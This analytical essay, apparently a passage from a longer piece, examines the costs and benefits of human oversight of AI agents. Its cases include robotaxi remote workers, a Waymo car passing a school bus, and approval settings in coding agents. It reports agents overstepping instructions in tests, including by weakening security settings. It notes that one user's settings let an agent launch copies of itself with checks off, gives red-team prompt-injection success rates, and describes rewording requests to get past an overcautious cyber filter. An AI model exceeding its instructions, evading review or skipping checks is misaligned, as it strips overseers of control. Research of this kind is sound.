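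Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote workers are and can add workers or reduce the number of available cars. That should help when demand rises gradually, but a blackout can cause a surge while the cars are already carrying passengers. Interiano writes that Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway, though a car on a crowded city street may have nowhere to pull over.

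### A wrong answer about a school bus

A worker who answers promptly can still be wrong. On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came upon a school bus that was picking up children. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

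The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to do so. Three other cars then passed the bus, and the Waymo car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. The worker, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind followed, and there was no crash.

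These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Markey's office asks whether the worker lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture because of a slow connection. Both seem unlikely, because the worker was in Michigan and Waymo puts the typical delay to its US centres at about 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when the bus is standing still.

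The car had acted correctly before it requested help, and it would have obeyed the law if it had waited for the bus to leave. Waymo stresses that its cars can reject a worker's advice, but this safeguard is weakest when it is most needed. A car that cannot reliably detect whether a bus has its signals on has little basis for rejecting the worker's answer.

One case can't show how often workers are wrong. If they answer one request for every 6 to 57 miles, as in the calculation above, they answer roughly 70,000 to 700,000 a week. Even if only one answer in 10,000 were wrong, there would be 7 to 70 mistakes a week. For questions where waiting is safe and a mistake could kill a child, Waymo could ask two workers and let the car go only if both agree. If each were independently wrong 1% of the time, both would be wrong once in 10,000 cases.

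Remote workers are unlikely to be the whole problem. Texas officials had already reported at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars in December 2025, a month before the car in Austin requested remote help. The NTSB is also investigating a passing on March 25, as Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports. The cars were still making this mistake after millions of miles of driving and a software fix aimed at it, with human advice and possibly without it.

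### Experienced users of coding agents

With coding agents, the user gains experience as well as the system. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people supervise Claude Code, which still asked for approval by default at the time. New users let the agent run without any approval requests in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. According to jc-aiwiki, a collection of notes on AI research, the share is over 40% among users with 750 or more sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

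These two trends fit together. Users who approve every step can stop a mistake by refusing a request, so they seldom need to interrupt, but once they switch the requests off, they can only step in while the agent is working. The rise in interruptions shows that many experienced users still pay some attention, but it doesn't show that they catch as much, because an interruption can come too late, such as after the agent has deleted a file.

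Cohen and Hutter's agent asks for help less over time because it has learned what the mentor would do, whereas Claude Code asks experienced users less mostly because they have changed a setting. Anthropic describes a gradual build-up of trust but acknowledges that part of the shift may come from users adjusting the default to their taste (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026). People who dislike the product also tend to leave long before their 750th session, so those who remain may have been more trusting from the start.

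Better evidence that the need itself has shrunk comes from Anthropic's engineers. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). If the engineers had merely become careless, the success rate would probably not have risen so much. But they work for the company that makes Claude Code and may know its weaknesses better than most users do.

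Over a similar period, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was steady, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic concludes that people were giving its models less freedom than the models could handle. But the same steady growth would appear if users were simply getting used to not checking.

Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands had 1,053 testers but did not compare new users with experienced ones. Repeating it with that comparison could separate the two explanations. If experienced users caught more of the commands while answering fewer requests, they would have learned where to look. If they caught fewer, much of the apparent fall in the need for help would be due to users supervising less.

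Even if the need for human help does fall, the drop may not last, because people give a more capable agent harder work. An engineer who no longer checks the agent's small bug fixes may ask it to reorganise a live database, a task with which neither of them has much experience.

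## Do customers, rivals and governments punish caution?

A company can't keep selling an agent that asks for help unless customers tolerate the requests. Pessimists about competition predict that customers won't, and that sellers will make their products less cautious to keep them from leaving. The market for coding agents is a good test of this prediction, because sellers publish their default settings, and Anthropic and OpenAI have reported how users get around those defaults.

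### Users who switch off approval

A Claude Code user who dislikes approval requests can change a setting instead of switching products. Most users have turned the requests off for at least some commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with them off. According to Anthropic, the share of users who had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval was growing by about one percentage point a week in June 2026.

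OpenAI found the same habits among users of Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that frustrated users switch to a "Full Access" mode with no enforced limits. Inside OpenAI, a sizable minority let Codex run any command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed the agent to launch another copy of itself with the checks off.

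So the alternative to a cautious default is often a setting in the same product that turns it off. If a quarter of sessions skip review and dangerous actions are spread evenly across sessions, even perfect reviewers can stop only 75% of those actions. An automated checker that catches 89% of the dangerous actions it reviews, as auto mode did in Anthropic's experiment, stops more overall as long as fewer than about 16% of sessions skip it.

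Customers also have a reason to prefer fewer interruptions. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. But these users chose the mode, and keen users of agents probably shipped more before they adopted it. If they already shipped 20% more, the mode would have added only about 4%. The extra changes may also be smaller or need more repairs.

Even a 4% gain in speed is tempting, because it is worth about $100 a week for an engineer paid $60 an hour. One extra $10,000 accident every two years would cancel that gain, but the engineer would notice the faster work every week and might never see the accident.

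### Do refusals make customers leave?

Refusals clearly annoy customers, but it is much harder to show that customers leave because of them. People complained about Fable 5's safeguards within hours of its launch, but complaints aren't a measure of how many people cancelled. Developers rarely publish cancellation figures, let alone the reasons customers gave.

Codex users have complained about its cybersecurity filter too. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, describes reports that harmless words such as "secrets", "token" or "scan" triggered it. A warning could persist into unrelated sessions, even after the user logged out. The verification process also blocked some users who tried to prove they were legitimate.

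Vaughan advises rewording requests, reporting mistakes and applying early for vetted access, which typically takes several business days. People who follow this advice stay with OpenAI but lose time getting around the filter. OpenAI wouldn't see that lost time as lost sales.

Employers often want more caution than their engineers do. Engineers at Nuro, the self-driving company, hated approving requests, but Vorwerck reports that the company considered skipping checks too dangerous to allow, for security and legal reasons. Before auto mode existed, one engineer built a substitute that approved routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. In June 2026, GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, let administrators stop employees from skipping approval requests in its Copilot agent, according to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026).

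This difference makes sense because the engineer loses time to every request, while the employer pays for most accidents. A seller can therefore lose favour with users and still please the buyer. At the consulting company Cognizant, people must approve an agent's transactions when legal, regulatory or ethical criteria apply, according to TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*. But the company's AI chief says it wants to delegate more to the agents as its trust in them grows.

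None of this shows how much extra a buyer would pay for a more reliable product. Anthropic stopped charging users on its main subscription plans for the small amount of computing that auto mode's checker uses. This removes a reason to switch the checker off, but it also means Anthropic absorbs the cost of caution instead of charging extra for it. Many buyers may also not be ready to compare products on safety. TechTarget cites a Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies planned to deploy agents within two years, but only 21% of respondents said they had a mature model for governing them.

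### How rival coding agents changed in 2026

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called the old default "purposefully conservative" and said it kept users from starting a large task and walking away. In April, OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex, in which a second agent, instead of the user, reviews actions that would leave the sandbox.

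Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the automated reviewer, which denies 7. Codex finds a safer route in 4 of the denied cases and stops to ask the user in the other 3. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720.

At $2 a review, 720 interruptions cost $1,440 and three cost $6. Manual approval is worth the extra cost only if, in every 70,000 actions, it prevents at least one more $10,000 harm than the automated reviewer does. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the artificial cases in which OpenAI had an agent overstep its instructions, for example by weakening security settings. Human reviewers would have to be very good to beat that rate, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

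Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, went further. According to its *Run Modes*, the company removed "Ask Every Time" for new users on May 22, although those users could recreate it by leaving their list of permitted actions empty. A week later, Cursor made its own version of Auto-review the recommended default.

Cursor also promoted the new mode with a pre-ticked box in its approval requests. A user who had chosen stricter settings and clicked "Run" without unticking the box switched modes for all later work. Boudreaux, in *Run mode not respected*, objected that this violated consent and warned that companies might drop the product over it. Cursor replied that the box was an intentional nudge but agreed that it wasn't clear enough about consent. This complaint shows that a seller can lose trust by loosening a product, but it is too little evidence to tell how many customers left.

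Microsoft kept manual approval as the usual default for Copilot in its VS Code editor. *Visual Studio Code 1.124* (2026) describes Autopilot, which runs every action without asking for approval, as "enabled by default", but this apparently means only that users can select it. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* still lists manual permissions as the default. Users can choose to have a model judge each action instead.

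OpenAI tightened some settings even as it reduced interruptions. In August 2026, it began requiring approval checks whenever a user selected its specialised cybersecurity model, and the automated reviewer does these checks where available. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also removed a shortcut for running Codex without approval requests, and made its sandbox block forbidden file locations on Linux and Windows where a failure might previously have allowed access. Users who want no limits can still choose Full Access.

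By late 2026, the four products handled risky actions in these ways:

| Product | Who normally decides by default | Can users turn approval off? | A stricter setting added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Pro, Max and Team) | An automated checker | Yes | Sending secrets outside is never approved in auto mode |
| Cursor | A sandbox and an automated checker | Yes | Optional approval before reading files outside the project |
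| Codex | The user | Yes | Approval checks for the cybersecurity model |
| Copilot in VS Code | The user | Yes, unless the employer forbids it | Employers can block the skipping of requests |

The pessimists are partly right, because rivals introduced similar ways to reduce interruptions to users within months of each other. But these companies replaced human approval with other checks, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that its checker catches more than most users do. The change doesn't look like a loss of caution if caution is judged by harm rather than by the number of approval requests. But it may make the product less safe for users who used to review every action carefully.

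Some developers would have preferred a different replacement. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, trusts sandboxes with fixed limits much more than a model's judgement. When auto mode launched, Willison pointed out that it allowed agents to install software a project already listed, even if an attacker had tampered with that software. OpenAI's *Auto-review* also recommends starting with the sandbox. If too many routine actions need review, it advises users to "fix the boundary first", for instance by opening one extra folder to the agent.

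Companies can also compete on safety when somebody measures it. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to attack coding agents with malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. The firm tried 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 5.83% of attempts (42) with Auto-review and 19.03% with Full Access.

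These results, which Anthropic used to advertise auto mode, mostly reflect a difference between the models. Even with permission checks off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. Auto-review made a much larger difference to OpenAI's model, cutting successful attacks by about two thirds. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test, so the comparison may be out of date.

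### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

Developers must also decide whether to build or release a model at all. In 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy setting out the safeguards it would need as its models became more dangerous. The policy implied that the company would pause development if it couldn't put those safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

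Anthropic (2026) explained that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. The company also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said that a developer acting alone might be unable to meet the policy's highest requirements. It cited a RAND report that called the strictest level of protection against model theft "currently not possible".

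Anthropic gave competition as a reason for easing its AI safety restrictions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports a statement in which the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

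In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report critics' fear that Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the commitment. Critics also fear that disclosing high risk in a report while carrying on will attract less attention than a real pause, which would have been a believable warning because it was costly. Other developers that modelled their policies on Anthropic's may now weaken them too. Williams and Freund add that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

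Williams and Freund are still fairly positive overall. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause. It also let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without similar protections. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. The new policy also requires regular public reports on risk, though Anthropic still largely judges its own progress.

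Anthropic gave up a promise that might have made it fall behind the other leading developers, but it kept its existing safeguards at full strength, which it says it had put in place without undue burden. In an April clarification, Anthropic (2026) added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

This fits the race model described earlier, in which a leader takes more precautions when it is further ahead. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic will adopt stronger safeguards under the new policy if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. The case is good evidence that competition can weaken a developer's promises, but it can't show whether Anthropic would have kept this one.

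### Governments push in both directions

Anthropic complained in February that governments were putting competitiveness ahead of safety. But in June, the US government penalised it for safeguards that seemed too weak. The government's export controls took Fable 5 off the market for 19 days and led to a stricter classifier.

Nineteen days is about 5% of a year. If a company expected one such suspension every year and lost all of the product's revenue each time, a stricter filter that prevented the suspensions would be worth up to 5% of the product's annual sales. If it expected a suspension only once in ten years, the filter would be worth at most 0.5%. Lasting damage to customers' trust would raise both figures.

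A sudden order can also encourage caution in the wrong place, because companies will guard most against whatever the government is likely to notice. In this case, weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic responded by calling for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. It also began drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easily people can find it and use it to do harm.

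The European Union's AI Act is more systematic. It requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them (European Commission, *Article 14*). High-risk systems include many used in hiring and lending, but probably not an ordinary coding agent.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this puts too much responsibility on providers. Over-reliance also depends on a system's design and on the setting where people use it. A regulator may also struggle to enforce a duty to make someone "aware".

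These rules don't yet put pressure on sellers of high-risk systems. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that an amendment postponed them, effective July 27, 2026. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. AI built into products as a safety component has until August 2, 2028. The delay is meant to give regulators time to prepare technical standards. Until the rules apply, a company that builds in careful oversight bears a cost that its rivals can avoid.

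### What makes a review meaningful

A law that only requires a person to click "approve" would add costs without much protection. EDPS, the EU institutions' privacy regulator, takes four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the decision, real freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. EDPS adds that they need enough time and must not fear that their employer will punish them for overruling the system.

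A coding agent's approval request usually meets some of these conditions. The user can refuse the command, usually without needing anyone's permission. But the request often contains too little information, and the user mainly wants to finish the program. Better information would help with the first problem more than the second.

Reviewers' intentions matter most when the harm falls on outsiders. EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow an AI system's recommendations when the system was designed to be fair, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A company's own employees may therefore do little to protect people whose interests conflict with the company's.

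Careful review can cost less than hasty review for each dangerous request it stops. Suppose 1% of requests are dangerous and the company reviews every request at $2 each. If reviewers catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, the company spends about $1,470 for each one it stops. If better explanations double the time and cost of each review but raise the catch rate to 60%, that falls to about $670.

### Liability and insurance

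In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its website chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares. The airline couldn't avoid liability by blaming the chatbot, but it had to pay only about C$812, including interest and fees.

An award that small gives a company little incentive to be cautious. If passing a question to an employee costs C$5, doing so saves money on awards only when the AI's answer would have more than about a 1 in 160 chance of leading to one. Most customers with a small loss never bring a case, so the average wrong answer costs the company less than the award. Liability should matter much more for an agent that can destroy a business customer's records, unless the contract leaves the loss with the customer.

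Approval requests make it harder to decide who should pay when an AI system causes damage. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that "ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens". VS Code shows a warning the first time a user turns off confirmation, which may help Microsoft argue that the user accepted the risk. But the EDPS warns against using human oversight to deflect accountability.

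There is little public evidence yet that insurers charge less to cover agents with sandboxes, backups and tested checkers. Insurers would need accident records to set such premiums accurately.

### When a cautious product can pay its way

A customer gains from a more cautious product when

*s* × *h* × *L* > *N* × *c*.

Here *h* is the number of extra harms the product prevents each month, *L* is the cost of each harm, and *s* is the share of that cost the customer bears and takes into account. *N* is the number of extra requests, and *c* is the cost of reviewing one.

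Suppose a cautious agent sends 400 more requests a month than its rival, at $2 each. Its reviewers catch 90% of the dangerous ones, which prevents one extra $10,000 harm every ten months. The first row below shows this case, and each of the others changes only what it names:

| Case | Monthly cost of reviews | Monthly loss avoided, as the customer sees it | Customer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $800 | $1,000 | $200 |
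| Each harm costs only $1,000 | $800 | $100 | −$700 |
| Half the loss falls on outsiders | $800 | $500 | −$300 |
| The customer never notices the harms | $800 | $0 | −$800 |
| Reviewers catch 13.6% instead of 90% | $800 | $151 | −$649 |
| A tenth of the requests prevent the same harms | $80 | $1,000 | $920 |
| A tenth of the requests, and half the loss falls on outsiders | $80 | $500 | $420 |

In this case, the seller could charge up to $200 a month more than its rival and still keep a well-informed customer. If better design lets the seller prevent the same harms with 40 requests, the product pays for itself even when the customer bears only 8% of the loss.

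A rule that binds every seller helps most when half the loss falls on outsiders and the product still needs all 400 requests. The reviews then save $200 a month more than they cost overall, but the customer loses $300 and would choose a less cautious rival if one were available. The same rule would do harm if reviewers caught only 13.6% of the dangers, because every company would pay $800 a month to avoid $151 of losses.
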